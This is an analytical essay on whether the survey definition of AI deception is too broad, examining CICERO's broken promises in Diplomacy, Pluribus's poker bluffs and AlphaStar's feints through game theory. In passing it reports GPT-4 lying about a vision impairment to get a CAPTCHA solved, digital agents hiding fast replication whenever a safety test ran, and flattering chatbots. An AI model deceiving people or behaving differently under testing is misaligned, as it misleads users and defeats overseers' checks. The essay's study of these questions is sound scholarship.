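# Is the behavioural definition of AI deception too broad? CICERO, Pluribus and AlphaStar in the surveys

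## How do surveys of AI deception define it?

Research on AI deception studies AI systems that lead people, or other systems, to believe something false. Examples range from chatbots that flatter their users to programs that mislead their opponents in games. In *AI Deception*, a widely cited survey published in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) described more than a dozen systems that in their view had learned to deceive.

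Three of those systems play games. Meta built CICERO to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and conquest, and in one match it promised to protect England after agreeing with Germany to attack it. DeepMind's AlphaStar plays the video game *StarCraft II*, in which players see only part of the map. It learned to feint by sending troops towards one target to draw the opponent away from the real one. Pluribus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, bluffed. It did not have the best cards, but it bet an amount that usually signals a strong hand, and the other players folded.

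Park and colleagues count broken promises, feints and bluffs as deception, though people who play these games may find them unremarkable because they are a normal part of play. Their definition depends on what a system does and the beliefs this produces in others. It does not require the system to intend anything, whereas most philosophers have used the word to imply intent.

### Lying and deceiving

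Philosophers distinguish lying from deceiving, though the words overlap in everyday speech. James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists three separate questions: how to define lying, how to define deceiving, and whether lying is always a form of deceiving. On the most common definition of lying, which Mahon sets out, a person lies only by stating something she believes to be false, so nobody can lie by leaving something out.

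Deceiving someone means affecting what they believe, and it can be done without words. In an example from *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, Jude hides the last chocolate bar in his room without saying anything to Jessica, and she comes to think that there is none left in the house. A false statement, however, doesn't deceive anyone if nobody believes it.

Pluribus and AlphaStar make bets and moves but no statements, so they cannot lie. CICERO writes messages to the other players, so it might lie or deceive. Park and colleagues do not always distinguish lying from deception. In the appendix where they defend their definition of deception, they compare it with philosophical definitions of lying.

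The traditional definition of deception also requires that the deceiver intend to cause a belief that they do not themselves hold true. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* says that people can mislead each other inadvertently, but they deceive on purpose. Writing about AI usually cites the philosophers Mahon and Thomas Carson for this intentional definition. For example, *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) traces Ward and colleagues' formal definition of deception for AI systems, which keeps the word "intentionally", to Carson and Mahon.

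Philosophers include the condition to rule out cases where one person misleads another by accident or mistake. Someone who misremembers a street and gives a stranger wrong directions has misled him, but hardly anyone would say that she deceived him. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* agrees that a satisfactory account must exclude such cases, and says that most scholars have used intention to do so. The paper argues that the test should instead be whether the function of the behaviour is to mislead, because animals and plants deceive too, and most of them cannot form intentions.

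Intentions are also hard to establish from outside, which is a practical reason to look for a substitute. *Domain-independent deception*, which aims for a definition that a computer could check, starts from an intentional definition and then replaces intention with a test of whether exposing the manipulation would make the target much less likely to comply. A poker bluff meets this test, because an opponent who saw the cards would be much less likely to fold. Dropping intention is therefore reasonable and has precedents outside AI, but a definition that drops it needs another way to separate deception from honest error.

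### The 2023 definition, clause by clause

Park and colleagues define deception in their abstract as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs in the pursuit of some outcome other than ...". This definition has four conditions, and each raises its own difficulty.

Park and colleagues use "systematic" behaviour, rather than intention, as their criterion. They look for regular patterns of behaviour that tend to create false beliefs and that result from the system's optimising for something other than truth. Optimising here means adjusting behaviour, usually through training, to score better on some measure. The survey cites experiments in which Perez and colleagues found that chatbots voiced whatever political opinion a user's biography would lead one to expect. That is a pattern, whereas getting one date wrong is just an error. The survey does not specify how many instances make a pattern,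 or whether they must come from the same system in the same setting.

The false beliefs must arise "in others", so the target must have beliefs, though the deceiver need not. This causes no trouble when the targets are human, but it is harder to apply to one of the survey's own cases. Lehman and colleagues evolved digital agents under an automatic test meant to eliminate the fast replicators, and the agents came to hide their fast replication whenever the test was running. Here the target is a test, and deciding whether a test has beliefs is no easier than deciding whether the agents had intentions. "Inducement" is also narrow. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* points out that one can deceive by sustaining a false belief that the other person would otherwise have given up. A flattering chatbot does this when it agrees with a mistaken user. It did not cause the mistake,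 yet Park and colleagues class flattery of this kind as deception.

The paper describes the link between the false belief and the outcome in two ways. The abstract uses "in the pursuit of", while other parts use "as a means to". These conditions differ because a false belief that is a means to an outcome has to help bring it about, while one that merely arises in the pursuit of an outcome can be a by-product.

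The choice of wording determines whether at least one of the survey's cases counts as deception. Language models learn to predict how a text will continue, and since people often write down common misconceptions, the models repeat them and may misinform readers. But the prediction is just as good if no reader believes it, so the reader's false belief doesn't contribute to the outcome. This imitation is deception under the "pursuit" wording but seems not to be under the "means" wording, though Park and colleagues apply the latter to it without comment. A bluff fits the "means" wording better, because if it gives opponents a false belief at all, that belief is how the bluffer wins the pot.

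Last, the outcome has to be something "other than the truth". The phrase is odd, because truth is not normally called an outcome, and elsewhere the survey refers to saying what is true or seeking the truth. Its appendix makes clearer that the clause is meant to distinguish a speaker whose goal is to tell the truth from one who has some other goal. That distinction suits chatbots, but it excludes nothing done by a program built to win a game. Winning is the only outcome Pluribus or AlphaStar ever pursues, in their most transparent moves as much as in their bluffs and feints. The clause is more relevant to CICERO, since Meta trained it to send messages that matched the actions it expected to take.

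The wording varies within the preprint as follows.

| Part of the preprint | Word for the causing | "In others" | Link to the outcome | Outcome other than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | inducement | absent | in the pursuit of | the truth |
| Executive summary | production | present | as a means to accomplish | the truth |
| Introduction | inducement | present | as a means to accomplish | saying what is true |
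| Section on general-purpose systems | cause | present | as a means to achieve | seeking the truth |
| Appendix | causes | present | as a way of promoting | seeking the truth |

Most of this variation is harmless, except in how the definition links false beliefs to an outcome. The body of the paper mostly uses the stricter "means" wording, but the abstract, which catalogues copy, uses the looser one.

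The journal version, *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024), does not settle the matter, because two university records of it word the definition differently. Australian Catholic University's record has a rewritten abstract, in which the false beliefs arise "in others to accomplish some outcome other than the truth", which is closer to the "means" wording. The University of Hong Kong's record keeps the preprint's "in the pursuit of".

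### The comparison with a human

Park and colleagues also use another test, which they present almost as an explanation of the definition. They write that, for the purpose of reducing risk, the relevant question is whether an AI system shows systematic patterns of behaviour that "would be classified as deceptive in a human". This test often gives the same result as the definition, but it can give a different one.

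A language model that repeats common misconceptions satisfies every clause of the looser wording. A person who did the same in good faith would be wrong, but her friends would not accuse her of deceiving them. The survey accepts that some readers will deny that flattery and imitation are really deceptive, on the ground that the system may not "know" it is producing false beliefs. It answers that deception is a varied phenomenon and that all these cases call for similar remedies.

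Behaviour can also count as deceptive by the human comparison without clearly meeting the definition. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave the model the task of getting a person to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. When the hired worker questioned the model, it claimed to have a vision impairment. Anyone would call this deceptive in a human. But a single conversation, in which a human evaluator also gave the model hints when it got stuck, is thin evidence of the regular pattern that the definition, read strictly, requires.

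These mismatches arise because the tests draw on different things. People classify one another's acts as deceptive largely by working out what the other person meant. Park and colleagues note in their introduction that we explain human deception by a desire to cause a false belief and an understanding that one's words are untrue. The comparison therefore requires imagining a person who behaves as the system did and judging her intentions, which brings back the condition that the definition left out. A defender could reply that the AI system itself still needs no intentions, because the human is only a standard for judging conduct. That seems right, though limited, and it works well for the CAPTCHA case, where there is little doubt what a person would have meant.

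The comparison works less well for games, because it brings in social convention as well as intention. Someone who bluffs at poker has certainly tried to mislead the other players. Whether people would *classify* her as deceptive depends on whether they mean that she misled someone or that she did something underhand, and their answer may change if she makes an equally empty threat in a salary negotiation. The definition at least doesn't depend on these conventions, because it has no clause about rules or expectations.

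### Where the definition came from

In IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*, Heather Roff had already considered setting intention aside, as the survey does. She started from a definition by Bond and Robinson, who study the evolution of deception: "false communication to the benefit of the communicator". She observed that a strict reading of intent would require an AI system to have a theory of mind, an understanding of itself and of what others want and believe. But if an agent can deceive unintentionally, she wrote, "we really have opened the aperture" for existing systems to count as deceptive.

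Kenton and colleagues took a similar approach in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), adapting a definition from the biologists Searcy and Nowicki. In that definition, a receiver registers something from a signaller, such as its look, an act or a message, and responds in a way that benefits the signaller. The signaller need not have any intention or belief. Kenton and colleagues call this functional deception, after Hauser, and contrast it with intentional deception, in which the signaller must intend to give the receiver a false belief.

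(The label "functional" is not reliable. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* applies it to Ward and colleagues' definition in spite of the word "intentionally" there. "Behavioural" is a safer name for a definition that looks only at a regular pattern of behaviour and its effect on others' beliefs.)

Park and colleagues' survey does not cite Kenton and colleagues. For "similar definitions" it refers to Carroll and colleagues (2023), who write about manipulation by AI systems, and to Evans and colleagues. *Truthful AI* (Evans and colleagues, 2021) defines an AI lie as a false statement "strategically selected and optimised" to benefit whoever makes it, with hardly any of the optimisation aimed at making it accurate. This resembles the survey's definition in using optimisation in place of intention, and a lack of concern for truth to rule out honest error. But Evans and colleagues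 are defining lies, which are statements, whereas Park and colleagues apply the idea to anything that produces a false belief, including a bet or a troop movement.

The 2023 definition also omits the requirement, found in Bond and Robinson, Kenton and colleagues, and Evans and colleagues, that the deceiver benefit. The outcome only has to be something other than truth, whoever gains by it. This allows the definition to include imitation, since it is hard to say what a language model gains by repeating a misconception. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), takes its formal definition from signalling theory and restores the older condition, referring to outcomes that benefit the system itself.

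### What later authors did with it

Later work has repeated the survey's examples more consistently than its definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), repeats the accounts of CICERO's fake alliance with England and AlphaStar's feints, but defines deception as a mismatch between what a model's internal representations suggest and what it outputs. CICERO formed plans and wrote messages about them, so it is at least clear what a mismatch would be. AlphaStar's output is a troop movement, and it is unclear what internal state the movement is supposed to contradict. Both examples may well meet the chapter's definition, but citing the survey does not show that they do, because its evidence comes from game records and outward play.

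Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome". They cite the survey, Apollo Research, and Ward and colleagues for this definition, but it drops the survey's clause about truth and adds "attempting", so a failed bluff counts as deception. The added word also makes intent a requirement again, and Smith and colleagues confirm this when they exclude false statements that a model makes knowingly but without deceptive intent. They have good reason to be narrow, since they want to know whether a detector can catch a system that is scheming against its developers. However, the survey they cite uses a definition that was designed to avoid requiring intent.

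The survey has also reached policymakers. The United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on AI Deception* lists it as a resource.

### The charge of overbreadth

A definition suffers from overbreadth when it covers cases that should fall outside the concept. Against the 2023 definition the charge has two parts.

A stick insect's body regularly leads predators to mistake it for a twig, which helps it survive. The behavioural definition sets no condition on the deceiver's mind, so nothing obvious in it excludes this kind of camouflage. Roff accepts this result in IEEE Spectrum, calling camouflage a deceptive act. Smith and colleagues grant that the insect is deceptive "in a sense" but set such cases aside as irrelevant to the systems that worry them.

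The other part of the objection concerns routine strategy. A player who never misled anyone would be easy to beat in an imperfect-information game, where some relevant facts, such as opponents' cards or troops, are hidden. Park and colleagues themselves say that deception is especially likely to emerge in systems trained to win games with a social element. The objection is that if every bluff and feint counts as deception, saying that a poker program has learned to deceive may add little to saying that it has learned to play poker.

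The objection matters in practice because the label affects how a system would be regulated. Park and colleagues want regulators to treat AI systems capable of deception as high-risk or worse, and they explicitly include special-use systems, their term for systems trained for one task, such as a single game. Taken literally, their proposal would require risk assessment and human oversight for a poker program because it bluffs.

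## Do a poker bluff and a StarCraft feint cause false beliefs?

Every wording of the 2023 definition requires a false belief, so a bluff or a feint counts as deception only if it causes an opponent to believe something false. Park and colleagues say little about this in *AI Deception*. They report that the other players folded in response to the bluff, but a player can fold without believing anything false. They don't report how the opponent responded to the feint. To find out whether Pluribus and AlphaStar misled anyone, we have to look at how they choose their moves and how much their opponents could know about those choices.

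### How Pluribus learned to bluff

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and combines them with five cards that everyone can see. Players bet in four rounds, and anyone who folds gives up the pot. In the no-limit form, a player may bet any amount up to all of her chips, so she can win with weak cards by betting enough to make everyone else fold.

Pluribus learned to do this by playing against copies of itself, using a training method that minimises regret. The regret for an action is the number of chips it would have won minus the number that the program's current strategy wins on average in the same position. After each practice hand, the program calculates the regret for each alternative and adds it to that action's running total. It then takes the actions with high totals more often. Poker has too many possible sequences of play to go through them all, so Pluribus used a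 variant called Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation. The commentary *Let’s Read* explains that this variant samples some of the actions on each pass and leaves the rest for later passes.

The copies learn to bluff through this process without being told to. Suppose they begin by betting only on strong hands. When one copy bets, the others then do best to fold, and once they all do, a bet on a weak hand would have won the pot. The regret for not having bluffed builds up, and the copies start to bluff. If they bluff too often, calling their bets becomes profitable and bluffing starts to lose chips. Vitalab's *Superhuman AI For Multiplayer Poker* (2019), a summary of the research, explains that in a game with hidden information, the value of an action depends on how likely the player is to take it. In chess, by contrast, a good move stays good however often a player makes it.

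Self-play gave Pluribus a complete but rough strategy, which its developers call the blueprint. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the blueprint is enough for the first round of betting. After that, Pluribus searches several moves ahead during play to find a finer strategy for its current position. It calculates how it would act with every hand it might hold at that point, not just the one it has, and balances the strategy across all of them so that opponents cannot easily infer its cards from its bets. It then acts on its real hand. A bluff by Pluribus is therefore part of a strategy that also covers its strong hands.

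In two-player poker, a program can aim for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. Playing an equilibrium strategy ensures that the program will at least break even (Fortune, 2019). That assurance is gone with six players, and Vitalab reports that Pluribus's developers looked for a strategy that beat humans in practice instead of an equilibrium. Pluribus may therefore bluff more or less often than it would in equilibrium. This matters because opponents' beliefs have some special properties in equilibrium.

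In training, Pluribus was scored in chips and got no credit for misleading anyone. It would have done just as well against opponents who folded for some other reason. Its bluffs can still count as deceptive under a behavioural definition, but we can't determine from the training method whether they caused false beliefs.

### The experiment, and the hand in the video

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, tested Pluribus in six-player no-limit hold'em. Lu reported in *AI beats professionals at six-player Texas Hold ’Em poker* (2019) that Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five humans at a time, and another 10,000 in which five copies of the program faced one professional. It came out ahead in both formats. Its opponents were 15 leading players who had each won more than $1 million at the game.

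Facebook AI, the Meta laboratory where Brown worked, put the winning margin at about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar, or about $1,000 an hour against five humans. Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* gives about $480 per 100 hands. Brown told the magazine that elite professionals hope to win roughly this much from weaker players.

These results show that Pluribus plays very well, but not how much of its winnings came from bluffing. A strong player also wins by folding early and by getting paid on good hands.

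Park and colleagues wrongly call Pluribus the first AI system with superhuman performance in "heads-up" no-limit hold'em, the two-player form of the game. Their own description of the bluff has Pluribus facing five opponents. An earlier program, Libratus, achieved the heads-up result in January 2017, when it beat four top professionals, playing them one at a time over 120,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm reported the win in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. The error does not affect whether Pluribus bluffed, but it might lead a reader to credit Pluribus with the theoretical assurances of two-player poker, which it does not have.

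Park and colleagues cite a single hand in a Carnegie Mellon video as evidence that Pluribus bluffs. One hand can show that a program is able to bluff, but it is poor evidence of a systematic pattern.

Their description, that Pluribus bet heavily without the best cards, also fits a bet that was not a bluff. Pluribus cannot see its opponents' cards, so it can bet on a good hand that happens to be second best. To establish that it bluffed, one would need to know that its hand was weak compared with the hands on which it usually makes such bets.

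There is better evidence that Pluribus bluffs regularly. For *Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually* in *The Wall Street Journal*, Hernandez (2019) interviewed Jason Les, a professional with 15 years' experience who repeatedly fell for the program's bluffs and said that playing it felt "very hopeless". The program's method also suggests this, because a program that balances its bets across strong and weak hands will bluff a certain share of the time whenever a similar position comes up. So the survey is right that Pluribus bluffs regularly, even though its citation does not establish this. It is harder to say how the bluffs affected opponents' beliefs.

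### A game with one bet

Nobody can work out by hand what a player should believe at each point in a six-player poker game, but a much smaller game contains the same problem. Two players each put in 1 chip, making a pot of 2. One of them, the bettor, receives a hand that is certain to win or certain to lose, with equal probability. Only she knows which. She can bet 2 chips or check (decline to bet). If she checks, they show their hands and the winner takes the pot. If she bets, the other player, the caller, can fold and leave her the pot, or put in 2 chips of his own and see her hand.

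With a winning hand, she loses nothing by betting and gains 2 chips if he calls. She must also decide what share of her losing hands, *b*, to bet. Her bets then consist of winning hands and bluffs in the ratio 1 to *b*, so the probability that she has a winning hand when she bets is 1/(1 + *b*). If he calls, he wins 4 chips (the pot plus her bet) against a bluff and loses 2 against a winning hand. Calling and folding are equally good for him when 4*b* = 2, which gives *b* = 1/2.

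He must likewise call at a rate that leaves her indifferent between bluffing and checking with a losing hand. If he calls a share *c* of her bets, a bluff wins her 2 chips when he folds and loses her 2 when he calls, so it earns 2(1 − *c*) − 2*c* on average. Checking a losing hand earns nothing, so the two are equal when *c* = 1/2. In equilibrium, she bets every winning hand and half of the losing ones, and he calls half of her bets.

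Her average share of the pot, after subtracting any bet she made, is now 1.5 chips. A winning hand brings her 2 chips when he folds and 4 when he calls, for an average of 3, while a losing hand averages zero. If she never bluffed, he would fold whenever she bet, and her average would be 1. The table compares her equilibrium strategy with never bluffing and with bluffing every time.

| Losing hands she bets | Caller's confidence in a winning hand after a bet | Caller's best reply | Bettor's average share | Caller's average confidence in the truth |
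|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Always fold | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 2/3 | Folding and calling equally good | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| All | 1/2 | Always call | 1 | 1/2 |

At the equilibrium, the bluffs earn nothing, because half of them win the pot and the other half lose an equal amount. Her extra half chip comes entirely from her winning hands, because the caller now pays to see some of them.

This complicates the "means" wording of the definition, on which a false belief has to help bring about the outcome. In a single bluffed hand the wording fits well enough. He folds because he thinks she may well have a winning hand, and she takes a pot that she would otherwise have lost. But over many hands she profits because he doubts bets that she makes with good cards. The false belief wins particular pots, and the justified doubt makes the money. (Against a caller who folds more than half the time, the bluffs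 do earn chips directly.)

### What the caller believes

Before the bettor acts, the caller thinks there is a 1/2 probability that she has a winning hand. If she bets, his estimate rises to 2/3. In a quarter of all hands she bets with a losing hand, and this bluff misleads him in the sense that it makes him more confident that she has a winning hand when she doesn't.

His belief is nevertheless calibrated, meaning that his degree of confidence matches how often the thing he believes turns out to be true. He thinks that two thirds of her bets come from winning hands, and two thirds of them do. Nor has her strategy as a whole left him worse informed than he was at the start. She has a winning hand half the time, and he then places 2/3 of his confidence in the truth. In the quarter of hands where she bluffs he places only 1/3 in it. In the remaining quarter she checks, and he knows for certain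 that she has a losing hand. The average is

(1/2 × 2/3) + (1/4 × 1/3) + (1/4 × 1) = 2/3,

compared with 1/2 before she acted.

The improvement does not depend on the particular numbers. If a player knows the other's strategy and draws the right conclusions from each move, his average confidence in the truth cannot fall, and his beliefs cannot shift in one direction on average. Over all hands, the caller's average confidence that the bettor has a winning hand is still 1/2, because the hands where she checks cancel out the hands where she bets. The same is true of spoken lies. If "systematic" meant that the target's beliefs must be wrong on average, nobody could deceive an opponent who understood their strategy and drew the right conclusions from it.

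### Does the bluff meet the definition?

The answer depends on how one reads "false belief" and "systematic". If a false belief means accepting a false statement, it is doubtful that the caller has one. He thinks the bettor more likely than not has a winning hand, but he is unsure enough to pay 2 chips half the time to find out. If beliefs come in degrees, and greater confidence in a falsehood counts as a false belief, every bluff produces one.

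"Systematic" could describe the bluffs alone, since she makes them at a regular rate and each one moves his beliefs away from the truth. It could also describe her betting as a whole. Whether that tends to create false beliefs depends on what one compares it with. He knows more than he did before she acted, but less than he would if she never bluffed, since he could then tell exactly what she had from her bets and checks.

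A bluff therefore meets the definition if beliefs come in degrees and the pattern consists of the bluffs only. That seems to be the natural reading for someone who wants to call Pluribus deceptive, and it isn't unreasonable, but it is too broad even within poker. At a regular rate, a player will bet on a good hand that, unknown to her, is second best. Each time, her opponents become more confident that she is ahead when she is not, and if they fold she wins a pot she should have lost. Her aim is to win chips, so the clause about an "outcome other than the truth" doesn't exclude her either. This reading therefore counts her as deceptive, although she played her cards straightforwardly and was unlucky.

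The unlucky player and the bluffer differ in what they know. The bluffer acts on information that her opponents lack, and this information makes her bet misleading. The 2023 definition doesn't require the player to act on such information. It could do so without referring to intentions, since Pluribus's choice of action plainly depends on its own cards. The survey's only description of the hand in the video is that Pluribus did not have the best cards, which fits the unlucky player as well as the bluffer.

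All of this assumes that the caller knows the bettor's strategy, but the professionals who played Pluribus had to estimate how often it bluffed from the hands they saw. If they underestimated this, they were on average too confident that it had a strong hand when it bet, and their beliefs were systematically false even on the strictest reading.

One could test this with records of the hands. When a single opponent remains in the last round and Pluribus bets the size of the pot, calling is profitable if more than a third of such bets are bluffs. If half of them were bluffs and the professionals still folded most of the time with hands that could beat a bluff, that would be good evidence that they misjudged the program. Les's experience of losing repeatedly to bluffs is weaker evidence, because even a player who makes no mistakes loses to many bluffs. The caller in the one-bet game, for example,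 folds to half of them.

### How economists define deception in games

Economists who study games have faced the same difficulty, because in standard theory players know one another's strategies and reason correctly. They have mostly either defined deception so that it is possible even between such players, or dropped the assumption that everyone reasons correctly.

Joel Sobel takes the former approach in "Lying and Deception in Games" (2020). Roughly, he counts a message as deceptive if another message would have given the receiver more accurate beliefs. In the one-bet game, a bettor with a losing hand could have checked, and the caller would then have known the truth. After she bets, he gives the truth a probability of only 1/3. So a bluff is deceptive, even though the caller has reasoned perfectly, but a bet on a winning hand is not. Sobel treats lying separately, as requiring messages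 with an accepted meaning, which fits the point that a program that only makes bets cannot lie.

Sobel's test also does not count the unlucky player as deceptive, because her bet gives the others a more accurate idea of what she knows, which is the strength of her own hand. Like the 2023 definition, his test does not depend on what the sender intended. But it is broad enough to count a player who checks with a winning hand to hide its strength as deceptive, and perhaps also anyone who could have revealed something and kept quiet.

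David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel take the other approach in "A Theory of Deception" (2010). Players in their model know how others behave on average across a range of situations, but not how that behaviour differs from one situation to the next.

Suppose the caller in the one-bet game has learned over many evenings that nine bets in ten come from winning hands, and he assumes the same of a bettor who bluffs much more than most. He expects a call to lose him 1.4 chips on average (4 × 1/10 − 2 × 9/10), so he always folds, and she can bet every hand and take the pot each time. He puts the chance that she has a winning hand at 9/10, when it is really 1/2. This case fits either reading of the 2023 definition, because his beliefs are systematically false and her winnings depend on that.

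Vincent Crawford's "Lying for Strategic Advantage" (2003) models players who misrepresent their intentions. His example is June 1944, when the Allies feinted at Calais and landed in Normandy. He assumes that some players are fully rational, that others follow simpler rules, and that neither side knows which kind it is facing. In some versions of the model, rational players exploit the simpler ones but are not fooled themselves. The same false message can therefore deceive one opponent while another still judges the odds accurately.

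Sending a message in Crawford's model uses up no resources. Kenneth Hendricks and Preston McAfee, from whom Crawford took the example of the landings, deal with the military case more directly in "Feints" (2006). In that paper, the attacker moves real forces, which the defender sees only imperfectly. Troops sent to the wrong place are not available at the right one, so the attacker has a reason not to send them there without a purpose. The defender therefore has some reason to take a visible deployment seriously, and a feint exploits this.

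The two approaches require different evidence to decide whether a program deceived its opponents. Sobel's test requires knowing only the program's strategy and the alternatives open to it. The other economists make deception depend on the opponent's limitations, so applying their definition requires finding out what the opponents understood about the program. Park and colleagues provide neither kind of evidence for Pluribus, though the first is easy to get from the way the program works.

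### The evidence for AlphaStar's feints

With AlphaStar it is less clear that the behaviour occurred. *StarCraft II* players gather resources, build an army and attack each other on a map where each can see only the areas near their own units and buildings. This restriction is called the fog of war. Park and colleagues claim that AlphaStar's game data demonstrate its feints, in which it sends troops somewhere with "no intention" of attacking. (Having defined deception without intention, they need the word to say what a feint is.)

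The only source they give for this is a January 2019 Vox article by Kelsey Piper. Its opening, reproduced in pbokelly's *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game* (2019), is about the public demonstration in which AlphaStar "won all but one of the games it played". A claim about what game data demonstrate needs an analysis of the games, though a journalist may well report correctly that a program feinted. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's own account of those matches, discusses the program's training, strategies and speed at some length and does not mention feints.

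The survey also says that these deceptive abilities helped AlphaStar "defeat 99.8% of active human players". That figure comes from *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in October 2019. It is for a later version of the program, called AlphaStar Final, which differed in several ways from the one in the January demonstration.

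| | Version that won the matches shown in January 2019 | AlphaStar Final, October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Training against other agents | 14 days | 44 days |
| Playable races (the game's factions) | Protoss only | All three |
| Maps | One | Four |
| View | All visible parts of the map at once | A movable camera, as for human players |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Players on Battle.net, the official online service |
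| Result | 10 wins in 10 games | 61 wins in 90 games |

The only AlphaStar version to lose in January was a third one, a prototype with a camera view that DeepMind had trained for only seven days. It lost once. The figure of 61 wins is from Scientific American.

AlphaStar's rating, calculated from its 90 games, placed it above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The rating is an estimate of strength. AlphaStar did not defeat 99.8% of those players, and almost none of them ever played against it.

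The difference between versions matters for feints because a feint usually requires a player to divide its forces and manage both parts. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) observed that the January version could control units in several places more easily because it saw the whole map, and that it did this to great effect. The prototype with a camera view seemed to split its forces less readily. Korzekwa notes that this prototype also had less training, so the camera may not be the whole explanation. AlphaStar Final, the version with the famous rating, trained for much longer and may have overcome the problem, but we can't assume that it kept the January version's habits.

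The January feints are also hard to call systematic. DeepMind trained a league of competing agents and picked some of them to play. According to Korzekwa, the two professionals faced 11 agents in 11 games, so each agent played only once. A feint by one agent would be a single incident, and a pattern would have to span agents that DeepMind had deliberately encouraged to play differently. The training method could still have produced such a pattern, if a pattern may span several systems.

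It is also hard to know how much any feints contributed to winning. Korzekwa thought that the January version probably won through speed. He measured how many commands each side gave in five-second bursts. Professionals typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, and he found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar's peak was at least nearly 500 in each of its five wins against MaNa, and it wasted none of its commands. DeepMind argued that the program had instead won through better decisions. DeepMind limited AlphaStar Final's speed more strictly, so speed is a less likely explanation for that version's wins. But neither explanation gives a reason to single out deception as the cause.

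### Feints, diversions and abandoned attacks

When a group of units sets out towards a base and then turns back, the player may be feinting, or it may have meant to attack and retreated because the defences were stronger than expected. The October announcement from DeepMind (2019) includes a comment praising AlphaStar because it "knows exactly when to engage or disengage with its opponent". A program with that skill will call off many attacks, and if a second group strikes elsewhere while the first retreats, a spectator could easily mistake this for a feint.

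The player may instead be making a diversion, a real attack whose main use is to keep the opponent busy. DeepMind describes a strategy AlphaStar discovered in training: sacrificing two flying units called Oracles to disrupt the opponent's workers and economy. An opponent who brings troops back to deal with the Oracles has no false belief, because the threat is real and ignoring it would do damage. MaNa used harassing attacks of this general kind to beat the camera prototype, which managed its units badly in response. Diversions use up the opponent's attention and troops, so they would work even on an opponent who knew exactly what was happening.

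It should be possible to tell these apart using *StarCraft II* replay files, which list every command each player gave and can reproduce the whole match. DeepMind released the replays of all 11 games from January, and Vinyals and colleagues published replays with their paper. Someone looking for feints could first check whether the opponent had a unit or building close enough to see the approaching force, since a movement that nobody sees cannot mislead anyone. They could then check what AlphaStar saw just before its force turned back. If it had just run into unexpected defenders, it probably abandoned an attack. If nothing new had come into view, and its main army was already on the way to another target, a feint is the better explanation. A force that stayed and did serious damage was more likely a diversion.

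If a feint caused a false belief, the defender should also have moved troops towards the threatened area. Moving them away from the place where the real attack came would be stronger evidence, but still not conclusive, because a sensible defender who cannot tell which of two attacks is real may cover both. Like the caller in the one-bet game, he is uncertain and right to be. The professionals could be asked what they thought at the time, though memory and pride might affect their answers.

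Replays could also show where the feints came from. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human players, using 971,000 replays. AlphaStar then learned by playing against other agents, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but the training still penalised it for departing too far from human play. Human players feint, so AlphaStar could have copied the movements from them.

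Vinyals and colleagues tested a version of AlphaStar trained only by imitation, which was rated above 84% of human players. If that version feints as often as AlphaStar Final, the feints are probably a human habit that later training left in place. If AlphaStar Final feints much more often, or at better moments, then training to win has reinforced them. Park and colleagues could call the feints deception either way, since they also count it as deception when language models imitate common misconceptions. But only the second result would support their narrower claim that AlphaStar learned to exploit the fog of war strategically.

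The most informative test would need the trained program as well as its games. A researcher could set up the same position twice, once with an enemy scout watching the route and once without, and see whether AlphaStar sends its force each time. If it sends the force only when the scout is there, the movement is hard to explain as an abandoned attack or a diversion. If it sends the force both times, it may be following a routine that happens to confuse people. The behavioural definition could count that routine as deception too, if it regularly gave opponents false beliefs and helped AlphaStar win.

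## Did CICERO deceive its opponents or only play Diplomacy?

Unlike Pluribus and AlphaStar, CICERO wrote to its opponents in English, so anyone with a record of a game can compare what it told them with what it did. Park and colleagues made this comparison and called CICERO "an expert liar". Its developers at Meta had described it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because a program can report its plans honestly and still break its promises when its plans change.

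### Private talks and simultaneous orders

The seven players in *Diplomacy* each control a European power and compete for 34 regions called supply centres. Anyone who takes 18 wins outright. Otherwise the game ends by agreement or on a set date, and the players share the points according to how many centres they hold.

Every turn starts with private negotiations between pairs of players. All players then submit orders for their armies and fleets simultaneously. A unit may move, hold its ground or support another unit, including another player's. When two units with equal support try to enter the same region, usually neither succeeds, so a player who works alone makes little progress. But agreements aren't binding. A player who has promised support can attack instead, and her partner can't respond until the next turn.

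*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that CICERO played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. The negotiation periods lasted five minutes, and CICERO sent 5,277 messages. It averaged 25.8% of the points, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

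### How CICERO turned plans into messages

CICERO has a planner and a language model. The planner predicts the other players' moves from the board and the conversations so far, then picks the orders that should do best against those predictions. The language model writes a message to fit these orders and a set of orders for the recipient that would benefit CICERO. Bakhtin and colleagues call this pair of order lists an "intent", though it contains only moves and need not involve intention in the philosophers' sense. To make CICERO as honest as possible, the researchers had its side of the pair always be the orders it was planning to give that turn.

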